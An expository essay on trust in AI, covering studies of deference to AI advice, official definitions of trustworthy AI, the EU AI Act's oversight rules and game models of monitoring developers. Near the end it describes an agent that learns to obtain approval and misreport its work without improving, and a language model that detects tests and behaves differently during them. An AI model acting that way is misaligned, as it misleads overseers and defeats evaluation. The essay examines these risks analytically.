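Four studies by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants, found that people are averse to taking moral advice from AI. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on what people do with such advice. In the first, 189 people in Britain considered everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields.

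Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI and, when the advice was unselfish, as more trustworthy. Yet selfish advice moved people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with unselfish advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference. One adviser could still have been more persuasive than the other. The estimated difference between them was only about 2 points, but the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

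Larger studies make the result more credible. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more, but Everett and colleagues report that they moved their judgments towards the AI's advice about as much as towards a human's. Wolff also found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers across four studies.

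The second experiment by Landes and colleagues let 490 people learn whether their adviser was any good before it advised them on a dilemma. They first put questions to "AdviceAI", which the researchers had set up to answer either well or badly. The bad version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, against 38 for the good version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, and participants were about equally likely to be swayed by it whichever version they had used. After that one answer, their rating of the bad version rose to about zero.

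A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Selfish advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than the same advice followed by a restatement of the dilemma, which moved answers about 7 points toward the recommendation. Absurd reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, moved answers about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a rule of thumb: "this advice seems good enough".

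Whether this counts as trust depends on the account. People who move a slider about somebody else's laptop put nothing of their own in the adviser's care, so on Baier's definition their behaviour involves hardly any trust. Researchers often call the same behaviour persuasion. The experiments are better evidence of what Nguyen describes, a readiness to accept an answer without questioning it. They also show that people who report low trust on a questionnaire can still follow bad advice. Conversely, some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious.

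The mental qualities people see in a system also affect whether they take its advice. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports an experiment in which 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and could then revise their decisions on a model's advice. Those who rated it more intelligent took much more of the advice, but those who rated it more conscious did not, and those who rated its capacity for experience higher tended to take less. These users evidently didn't look for feelings in an adviser, although Ryan thinks trust requires a trustee that has them. Kelsall's account fits them better, because people who trust something *as* an adviser may want only competence from it.

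### Warmth and guilt as evidence

People who want company may look for other qualities. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti imagines that your car breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers offer help, one with a warm smile and the other in a monotone. Most people would rather trust the first. In humans, compassion is fairly good evidence that someone wants to help, and guilt is fairly good evidence that someone who has done wrong means to do better, because these emotions usually come with the motives they express.

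Chatbots usually sound compassionate when a user describes a personal struggle and guilty when a user complains of being hurt. Masotti argues that these displays of emotion lead people to trust systems that lack the underlying motives. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence Masotti cites about emotions and trust comes from studies of people, such as one in which apologies promoted forgiveness more when they conveyed guilt. A study reported by Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, suggests that people trust an artificial adviser when its style suits the seriousness of the situation, not simply because it is friendly.

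More direct evidence comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals win a victim's affection to steal money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed the same instructions, modelled on a scammer's methods. At the end, participants trusted the language model significantly more than the human, and they had sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it, but they had already come to trust it.

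The experiment shows that people can trust a language model in the way they trust each other, even when it lacks what that trust is supposed to be based on. We know the trust was misplaced from the instructions the researchers wrote, not from anything the participants felt. The sample is small, and because participants thought they were talking to people, the experiment doesn't show that anyone trusts a system they know to be an AI.

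### Too much trust or too little

Researchers can often tell that trust is misplaced when they already know the right answer. Everett and colleagues cite simulated flights in which people made more errors with automated recommendations than without them. They also cite evidence that people trust AI too much when making financial decisions or identifying enemy combatants. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, finds that people underuse systems that would help them and also rely too much on deficient ones.

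Some of these mistakes may benefit the people who make them. In one experiment cited by Everett and colleagues, participants reporting die rolls were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Other studies found that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and trust cars that protect passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. A passenger may have good reason to rely on a car that protects passengers, but a pedestrian could fairly question whether it is trustworthy for pedestrians too.

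Ratings of trust can't reveal these mistakes by themselves. One systematic review found that average trust in AI ranged from about 47 out of 100 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia. People in different cultures use rating scales differently, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, Malaysians may be too trusting, Spaniards may be too suspicious, or the systems they use may differ in quality. Researchers would have to test the systems to find out.

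## What do laws and standards mean by "trustworthy AI"?

Researchers can tell whether people's trust in a system is well placed only if someone has decided what the system should do. Governments and standards bodies have tried to settle this by defining "trustworthy AI". Their definitions differ, and most contain little about what philosophers think separates trust from reliance.

### Official definitions

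In 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. They list seven requirements for it. People must be able to make their own informed decisions and oversee the system. The system must be robust and safe, protect privacy and the quality of its data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and take account of its effects on society and the environment. The last requirement is accountability, which means that someone must answer for the system and its results.

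In the guidelines, trust concerns both software and "the qualities of the socio-technical systems involving AI applications", a passage quoted in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022). These systems include the people who build and run them. No single philosophical account covers all of this. Robustness is a form of reliability, so Coleman could accept it. Fairness is one of the ethical conditions that Zanotti and colleagues add to reliability. Accountability requires someone who can answer for failures, which fits Walker's and Hawley's accounts. None of the seven requirements mentions goodwill.

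Reinhardt reviewed about 100 sets of AI guidelines and found that they mix trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. No principle appeared in all of them as a condition of trustworthiness. She concludes that "trustworthy" has become an umbrella term for whatever people consider good, and that the guidelines rarely discuss conflicts between these goods, such as between transparency and privacy. Few of the guidelines treat the makers of a system or its training data as relevant to trust. One exception, on AI in healthcare, suggests that members of minorities should ask whether the AI will work well for them.

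In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and expects organisations to balance the characteristics against one another in each setting. It defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, Coleman's 1 − *p* and *L*. But Coleman's trustor counts only her own losses, whereas NIST also wants organisations to count harm to other people and to society.

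The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give the shortest definition, calling trustworthiness the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This resembles the view of Jacovi and colleagues that people trust a system to keep to a contract. It also has the same problem of who sets the terms, because the hospital and the man on dialysis were both stakeholders but expected different things.

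The words "in a verifiable way" depart further from the philosophical accounts. A friend can be trustworthy with a secret even if nobody could ever find out whether she kept it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system that behaves well is still not trustworthy if nobody can check its behaviour. That requirement is sensible for a product that strangers have to approve.

Researchers who study trustworthy AI have not agreed on a definition either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences and found 241 papers containing the word "trustworthiness". Only 43 met their criteria, which required a paper to do more than mention the need for trustworthiness. They also note that researchers use the word both for an objective attribute of a system and for users' perception of it. A friendlier interface could improve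 that perception without changing the attribute.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the guidelines and the NIST framework, is binding law. Under Article 1, one of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not define "trustworthy", although its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines.

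The EU AI Act's rules depend on how much harm a system could do. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and most face no special requirements. The heavy duties don't apply to a spam filter because its mistakes do less harm, even if it makes more of them than a credit-scoring system does. In Coleman's terms, lawmakers used the potential loss (*L*) to decide which systems need a high probability of being trustworthy (*p*).

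The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in a regulation adopted in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026 or earlier. The newest ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

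One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it conforms to the matching official "harmonised" standard. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how companies manage quality. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because they mainly bought time.

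The European Commission writes on its *AI Act* web page that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". But the requirements meant to ensure this won't apply for at least another year to the systems most likely to make someone lose a job or a benefit.

### How a provider shows human oversight

Human oversight appears in both the 2019 guidelines and the Act, so it is a good requirement to follow from the legal wording to the evidence. Suppose a company sells a city a system that recommends which families should receive financial aid, and caseworkers make the final decisions. Spain's AI supervisory agency uses a similar system as an example in its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025). Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to go through roughly these steps:

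1. **Design.** Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be such that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The company, which the Act calls the provider, must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the city to carry out, or do both.
2. **Enable the overseers.** Caseworkers must be in a position to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.
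3. **Document.** Under Annex IV, the company's technical file must assess the oversight measures needed. It must also give the system's accuracy, both overall and for specific groups, and include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
4. **Assess.** For this kind of system, Article 43 prescribes "internal control". The company verifies its own quality management and examines its own file, as Annex VI sets out. An outside body examines both under a different procedure, in Annex VII, but that procedure isn't for systems like this one.
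5. **Declare.** The company signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and thereby takes responsibility for its conformity.

The requirement to report accuracy for specific groups is valuable because it could have exposed the hospital model's weakness with dialysis patients before anyone was harmed.

Step 2 is harder to document, because the company has to provide evidence about people it doesn't employ. AESIA's guide recommends training that ends with an assessment, and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong answers to test whether users rely on it too much. The guide isn't legally binding, and the relevant European standard is still a draft.

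Suppose the company runs such a test, and caseworkers catch 60% of the planted errors. The test doesn't measure how often they overrule the system when it is right, which people also do. Whether the oversight is effective depends on both rates. If the system handles 10,000 applications and gets 400 wrong, the caseworkers will correct 240 of these and miss 160. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, they add 192 mistakes, for a total of 352, only 48 fewer than the system would make alone. If they wrongly reverse 3%, the total is 448, and the families would have been better off with no oversight.

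Article 14 sets no minimum for either rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A company could therefore complete its file honestly and still not know whether its system meets the requirement.

### Does any of this depend on trust?

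Article 14 and Annex IV do not use the word "trust". Article 14 refers to *relying* and *over-relying*, and is meant to keep caseworkers questioning the system, which is the opposite of trusting it in Nguyen's sense. For the law's purposes, it is enough that caseworkers rely on the software with good judgment. Reinhardt makes the related point that transparency reduces the need for trust by reducing uncertainty, although most guidelines present it as a way to build trust.

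Trust matters where the process depends on people. Families who apply for aid can't inspect the technical file, and the authorities may not ask for it until something goes wrong. Until then, everyone depends on the company to have tested the system properly and reported the results honestly. By signing the declaration, the company makes a commitment in Hawley's sense, and if it invented the test results, it has let the families down even though they never dealt with it. Hawley and Walker would count the company as trustworthy even if fear of a fine is what keeps it honest.

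The families also depend on the caseworker. The company can give her the power to reverse a recommendation, but it can't make her willing to use it, and her manager may be pressing her to clear cases quickly. The families need her to use her discretion well on their behalf, which is close to what Baier thought people need from those they trust. The Act's human oversight requirement therefore depends on trust in a philosophical sense, but it is trust in the company and the caseworker, not in the AI system.

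### "Conceptual nonsense"

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, became one of its best-known critics. He called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense. "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)", he wrote in 2019 (quoted in Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*). Ryan later objected to the guidelines on similar grounds.

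*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* traces this objection to the premise that trust requires a human trustee. Anyone who rejects that premise, as Nguyen and Nickel do, can use the phrase "trustworthy AI" without contradiction. Metzinger's sentence is also too strong, because it would rule out trustworthy companies and hospitals, which can let people down as institutions.

Metzinger also complained that an unethical government or company can do more harm if it acquires good, robust AI. A system that identified protesters with perfect accuracy would be valid, reliable and secure, and those qualities would make it worse for the protesters. The guidelines' demand that AI also be lawful and ethical is meant to exclude such a system, but testing the software would not reveal what its owner intends to do with it.

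Caltagirone and colleagues keep the word but extend it to machines only by analogy. They think trustworthiness belongs to a network of people, organisations and artefacts, and that regulation should define it for everyone involved in making an AI system. This view fits the oversight example, where the software was only one of the things that had to work. But it also makes "this system is trustworthy" a claim about so many parties that a family applying for aid would struggle to check it.

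### Acceptable risk

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Under the Act, a system may go on the market once its remaining risks are acceptable, and policymakers then describe it as trustworthy. But experts and officials can decide that a risk is acceptable without asking the people who will bear it. Trust also comes in degrees and changes with experience, while a system either satisfies the legal requirements or doesn't.

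For example, a regulator may rightly approve a drug that helps most patients and seriously harms one in 5,000. A patient whose family history puts her at special risk can agree with that decision and still have no reason to trust the drug with her health. She may also distrust the manufacturer because it once hid trial results, but take the drug anyway because nothing else works.

Laux and colleagues' distinction between trustworthiness and acceptable risk holds even on rational-choice accounts, which are the most favourable to the Act. A defender of these accounts might answer that trustworthiness just *is* acceptable risk. But Coleman's formula counts gains and losses to the trustor, while the Act's test concerns risks to the public. A risk that is acceptable on average can still be a bad bet for a particular group, as the hospital's model was.

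Despite this gap, a legal test is still needed, because somebody has to decide whether a company may sell a product, and that decision can't vary with each buyer's feelings. But it is a mistake to present the result as though it settled whether any given person should trust the product. Laux and colleagues suspect that the word "trustworthy" was chosen strategically, to "induce people to place trust in AI" so that they use it more (quoted in Caltagirone and colleagues). Article 1 gives this view some support, because it names the uptake of AI as a goal. Reinhardt found that most of the guidelines likewise value trust as a means to AI's economic and social benefits.

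### Four worldviews

*The Epistemologies of Trust*, the 2026 paper that Joubin co-wrote with David Broniatowski and others at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting worldviews, not to a technical gap that better drafting could fill. According to a summary from the university's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, people with a *technocratic* worldview treat trust as a matter of measurement, those with a *relational* view as a matter of agency and a social contract, those with a *critical* view as a matter of power, and those with a *pragmatic* view as a matter of "pedestrian verification", or everyday checking.

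A technocrat would want to know the error rate of the city's aid system, and a relational thinker would want to know how caseworkers and families deal with each other once it is in use. A critic would ask who decided to automate the decisions and whether families can refuse. A pragmatist might test the system on some old applications. The paper describes trust as a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that different groups can work on together while understanding it differently.

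This explains how so many governments, companies and academics could endorse trustworthy AI without agreeing on what it is. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that disciplines agree because they use the same word, and point out that numerical indicators don't match its many meanings. They propose a pluralistic framework that acknowledges the contradictions. This is useful for academic discussion, but an inspector still has to approve or reject a system when its error rate is low and families had no say in the decision to automate.

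*The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) examines how the word "trust" has moved from one area of law to another. Privacy law scholars wanted to rebuild trust between users and the companies that hold their data by giving those companies duties like a trustee's. Policymakers now promote trustworthy AI, which applies the word to the technology instead of the company. Companies could easily prefer this newer use, because the earlier one required them to deserve the trust.

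### Can compliance replace a relationship?

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that trust is a moral relationship, which people build over time and can withdraw. In their view, a system doesn't become trustworthy by meeting legal and technical standards. They argue that encouraging developers to make trustworthy systems shifts trust from people to artefacts and can obscure who is responsible. They also think that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a system that complies with every rule.

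Their alternative draws on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. One of their examples is a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help choose its goals, decide which data the developers may use, and define what counts as success, for example fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. After release, a committee representing all three groups would review the system's performance, and the developers could return to an earlier version if an update made the system worse.

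This could have helped the man on dialysis, because a patient at such a meeting might well have asked how many people like him were in the training data. The reason the answer mattered is clear without a theory of trust. But patients can have an excellent relationship with developers whose model doesn't work, and they would need measurements to find out that it doesn't.

Amugongo and colleagues want regulations to mandate collaboration with affected communities. Companies would then have to document their meetings for inspectors to check, and their relationship with those communities would become another matter of compliance. An inspector could verify that a meeting took place and that the company changed something as a result, but could hardly verify that anyone showed respect. So the proposal is better as an addition to checkable standards than as a replacement for them, and its most useful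 parts are the ones an inspector could check.

### What the label costs

Defenders of the phrase can accept much of this criticism and keep using it. People already call data and measurements trustworthy without implying that either has motives. "Trustworthy AI" can similarly be short for a set of properties such as accuracy, security and fairness. A procurement officer can list the properties they require, and a company can test its product against the list. *Keep Trusting* defends the phrase on the condition that people distinguish trust in AI from trust between persons.

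This reply works among specialists, who know what is on the list. The public may take "trustworthy" to mean more, since people seem to trust AI systems on moral grounds as well as for their performance. Someone who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy could conclude that it serves her interests, although no item on NIST's list concerns whose interests a system serves. She could also assume that someone independent has examined it, when the law may have let the provider do the examination.

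Either misunderstanding gives people a reason to stop checking, and encourages the over-reliance that Article 14 is supposed to prevent. It could also make a later failure feel like a betrayal, with no obvious person to blame. The Act limits the damage somewhat, because it creates no official "trustworthy" label for products. High-risk systems will instead carry the CE mark, which already appears on many everyday products and which few people read as a claim about character. But this doesn't stop politicians and advertisers from calling AI systems "trustworthy".

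The city could describe the system more plainly by telling families that the company did its own testing, that the software is wrong in about 4% of cases, and that a caseworker can overrule it. That would do less to promote the uptake of AI than calling the system trustworthy, but a family whose application failed would know it was worth asking someone to recheck the decision.

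## Can incentives and monitoring support the governance of AI?

A family will ask someone to recheck a decision only if it seems worth the time. The company that sold the city its software faces a similar choice about careful testing, which costs money. On a rational-choice account, good governance sets incentives so that companies profit from building safe systems and users benefit from relying on them, whatever anyone's motives are.

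Coleman's condition can't show whether such an arrangement would last, because it treats the trustee's chance of performing as fixed. In practice, developers may take less care when nobody checks, and people may check less when nothing has gone wrong. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this feedback mathematically in *Trust or Check?* and, like Ferrario, treat trust as reduced monitoring.

### Ten rounds with a developer

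In the model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer supplies either a safe system or an unsafe one throughout. In the main example, the user gains 4 from each round of using a safe system and loses 0.8 from each round of using an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 whenever the user uses its system. Making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round. An unsafe developer avoids this reduction but incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each round of use.

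Users follow one of five strategies. Some always use the system and never check it, and some never use it. Others check every round and stop using the system once they find it unsafe. A fourth group does the same, but checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. The fifth group also starts by checking every round, but after three unsafe rounds, when they have already stopped using the system, they check only occasionally whether it has improved.

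If *m* is the cost of one check, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User, if the system is safe | User, if it is unsafe | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it, never checks | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Checks every round | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475*m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
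| Checks less after three unsafe rounds | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − 0.475*m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If users never check, a developer earns 3.9 a round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe, so it has an incentive to be unsafe. If users check every round, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 in the first round and nothing in the other nine, an average of 0.39 a round, so it would earn far more by being safe.

Suppose all users try the system and a share *s* of them check every round. Developers do better by being safe when 3.5 is greater than 3.9(1 − *s*) + 0.39*s*, which happens when *s* is above about 11%. A fairly small minority of careful users can therefore give developers a reason to be safe, which also benefits the users who don't check.

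### The temptation to stop checking

The difficulty is that the careful minority pays for the checks. While developers are safe, a user who never checks gets 4 a round and one who always checks gets 4 − *m*, with nothing to show for the difference. Bashir and colleagues assume that people tend to copy whoever is doing better. In one version of the model, the share *x* of users following a strategy changes at the rate

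*x*(*f* − *f̄*),

where *f* is the strategy's average payoff and *f̄* is the average over all users. Developers change in the same way. So when developers are safe, checking declines, and once too few users check, unsafe developers start to earn more than safe ones and spread.

Users may be slow to start checking again. With an unsafe developer, checking every round cuts the user's loss from 0.8 to 0.08, a saving of 0.72 before subtracting the cost of a check, *m*. Checking every round is therefore better than using the system blindly only if the share of unsafe developers is above *m*/0.72. That threshold is 14% if a check costs 0.1 and 69% if it costs 0.5. If a check costs 1, checking every round is never better than blind use, and users do best to give up on the technology once more than five in six developers are unsafe.

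Bashir and colleagues ran simulations that began with equal numbers following each strategy. When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, all the developers soon became safe. When it reduced the payoff by 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking, developers exploited them, more vigilant users became common, and developers became safe again. When checking reduced the payoff by 1, most users at first adopted the technology without checking. Developers then became unsafe, and users abandoned the technology.

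The order of these outcomes is more believable than the exact costs at which they occur. In another version, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another, and developers mostly stayed safe even when a check cost 1. When the learners also experimented more often, 56% of developers were still safe when a check cost 2. When they learned fast and rarely experimented, every developer was unsafe by the time a check cost 1.

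The result also depends on how much harm an unsafe system does. The programmer who reviewed her coding agent's work spent half an hour to protect a saving of two hours, so each check took up a quarter of the benefit, or 1 in the model's units. But an agent that failed one task in ten would have lost her an average of 2.2 hours per task, a much larger loss relative to the benefit than the model's 0.8 out of 4. With losses that large, checking every round is better than using the system without checking once about a quarter of developers are unsafe. People will accept time-consuming checks when they know they have a lot to lose.

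### Penalties above the cost of safety

A larger penalty can make safety more profitable for developers even when users never check. If the penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 3.4 a round from these users, while a safe one still earns 3.5. Bashir and colleagues prove that a market in which every developer is safe and nobody checks is stable if and only if the penalty is greater than the cost of safety. A market in which checks alone keep developers safe is never stable, because a user who stops checking always does slightly better than her neighbours. Low-cost checks can delay the decline for a long time, but they can't prevent it.

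Penalties are not enough either. If unsafe systems do users more harm than good, a market with no users and only unsafe developers is also stable, however large the penalty. An unsafe developer with no users would owe no penalty. If it made its system safe, it would spend 0.5 a round on a product that nobody used. Users would lose by trying an unsafe system. Cheap checks make this outcome less likely, because they let cautious users try a system without risking much.

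Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend penalties that exceed the cost of safety, and checks that users can afford. To make checking cheaper, they suggest standardised documentation, accessible audits, independent evaluations and reports from "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

They also describe a case in which people keep using unsafe systems. Suppose an app saves each user a few minutes a day but sometimes leaks private messages. If users are still slightly better off with it, they will keep using it, so regulators can't infer from its popularity that it is safe. Developers have no reason to improve it unless the penalty is greater than the cost of making it safe.

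Bashir and colleagues warn that users should never trust AI companies fully. Yet in the stable, safe market they recommend aiming for, users never check anything. This works in the model because the penalty is automatic, whether or not a user notices the problem. In reality, somebody has to find the unsafe developer first. The model's penalty of 0.6 is best understood as an average, such as a fine of 12 that an agency imposes in one round out of 20. If the agency's budget is cut and it catches the developer in only one round out of 40, the average falls to 0.3, being unsafe becomes profitable again, and users' trust is no longer well placed.

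### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Regulators also need a reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an earlier game model, includes them as a third population alongside users and developers. Enforcement is costly, so regulators may neglect it. In the model, governments can prevent this by rewarding regulators who do a good job, which produces some safe development and some trust if the technology isn't too risky for users. Users can also prevent it by adopting AI only when regulators are effective, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive.

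The second solution requires users to know how effective a regulator is, which they can judge from its record, as patients can judge a certifier. But it also requires that users be able to refuse the system, which a family applying to the city for aid can't do.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) keeps the same three roles but has language models play them. In only some of the games, the user learns the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust. Researchers can test many rules cheaply this way, but they would need to run the same games with people before drawing conclusions about real users.

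### Checks that find nothing

*Trust or Check?* assumes that a check always reveals whether the developer is safe. Real checks miss things, but even poor checks deter unsafe development if users make them often enough and they don't all miss the same thing. Suppose every user checks every round, and each check has only a 10% chance of exposing an unsafe developer. An unsafe developer then keeps a user for about 6.5 rounds out of ten and averages 2.54 a round, still well below 3.5.

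The second condition fails when a check is only a formality. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that much so-called human oversight asks a person to approve or reject an AI agent's work without requiring them to understand it. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts may then get better at obtaining approval without getting better at the task. Suppose a coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a program by keeping the newer one. The report may be accurate, or it may only be what a busy programmer is likely to accept, and the programmer cannot tell which from the report alone.

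Lumbroso's remedy is to record, for every important choice, what would have made the agent choose differently. For instance, the agent could add that the older version still referred to a part of the program that someone had removed. The programmer can check that in a minute, so if the reason is false, she has a chance of catching it. Lumbroso cites evidence that ordinary explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers whether or not they were correct, and that people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they had a source to check. His examples of the remedy come from a few projects he ran himself, so they show that it can work but not how often it does.

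This affects how regulators should make checks easier. A company can make a check almost effortless by offering users a reassuring summary and a button marked "approve". In the model, *m* would be tiny, but such a check would never expose anyone.

The model also assumes that developers never change their behaviour, whereas real ones can behave well until people check less. Suppose a developer supplies a safe system for three rounds and then replaces it with an unsafe one. If the user never checks again, the developer averages 3.78 a round, more than it would have earned by staying safe. If she still checks a quarter of the time and her checks are accurate, it averages only 2.4. It is therefore worth continuing to check occasionally, even when a developer has a good record.

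### Fining the developer does not move the system

The developer is the trustee in all these games. As Bryson argued, punishment can't deter software, so fines and a damaged reputation affect an AI system only through what the developer does to it.

In the model, this distinction makes no difference because a developer who pays for safety always gets a safe system. Real developers can spend the money and fail. Suppose careful work makes a system safe only 80% of the time, and the developer pays the penalty whenever its system is unsafe, however hard it tried. Spending 0.5 on safety then reduces the expected penalty by 80%, so the spending is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 0.625. If careful work succeeds only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2, which is half of what the developer earns from the user. Penalties therefore need to be larger when developers have less control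 over whether their systems are safe.

Penalties that large might keep some systems off the market. Even when they don't, they only give a developer a reason to try and are not evidence that it has succeeded.

### Disasters too rare to test for

The programmer would need about 3,000 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,001, and some disasters are much rarer than that. If a system fails once in 5,000 uses on average, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent uses is

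(1 − 1/5,000)*ⁿ*.

If a system fails on average once in 5,000 trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 15,000 trials is about 5%. A tester therefore needs about 15,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to nearly 24,000. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

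No ordinary user can do this. Someone who used a system 20 times a day would need about two years to reach 15,000 uses, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Checking each answer does not deter the developer either. If the system's only fault is that one answer in 5,000 is disastrous, a user who checks ten answers will almost certainly find nothing wrong, so the unsafe developer will earn nearly 3.9 a round even if every user checks. To catch an unsafe developer, users would have to report failures to a body that pools the reports, or someone would have to examine how the developer built and tested the system.

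Such a risk is also hard to price. Suppose each failure does $1 million of damage. At a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, the expected damage is $200 per use. But after 1,000 clean trials, a tester can rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 1 in 334, so the expected damage could be anything from zero to about $3,000 per use. A user who gains $500 from each use can't tell from these trials whether the gain exceeds the expected damage, and an insurer wouldn't know what premium to charge.

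Fines for actual harm have a related weakness. If safety costs 0.5 per use and a disaster happens once in 5,000 uses, a fine imposed only after a disaster must exceed 2,500 to make safety worthwhile. If investigators trace only half the disasters to the developer, it must exceed 5,000. A young company may not have that much, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it adds no deterrence. This is a good argument for laws like the AI Act, which require companies to test systems and keep records in advance, so that an inspector can penalise a missing test before a disaster happens.

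All this assumes that the trials represent real use. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests and cut the car's emissions only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers designed it to do that, but a language model might detect signs of a test without anyone intending it to. Fifteen thousand trials without a failure would then show how the model behaves during tests, and more trials of the same sort would only make that estimate more precise. Testers can avoid the problem by randomly sampling real conversations, but then any failures affect real people.

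### Can control make people less trustworthy?

Monitoring may have a drawback even when it works, because someone who would have done a good job out of goodwill may do less for an employer who treats them as a suspect. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with a simple game between two people, a "principal" and an "agent". The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game.

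If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal could never lose by setting one. In fact most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. The averages were:

| Minimum the principal could set | Points given when free | Points given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

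Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the principal's average return from about 50 points to 24, but imposing a minimum of 20 raised it from about 35 to 51, because the extra points selfish agents had to give exceeded the points generous agents held back.

The result supports the view that trust should involve goodwill, since it shows that a motive can lead people to do things a contract doesn't require, and that control can weaken that motive. It doesn't show that control is always a mistake. The worst choice in this game was a weak requirement, which offended generous people without getting much from selfish ones. A law that required little more of AI companies than a signed statement of good intentions could have the same fault.

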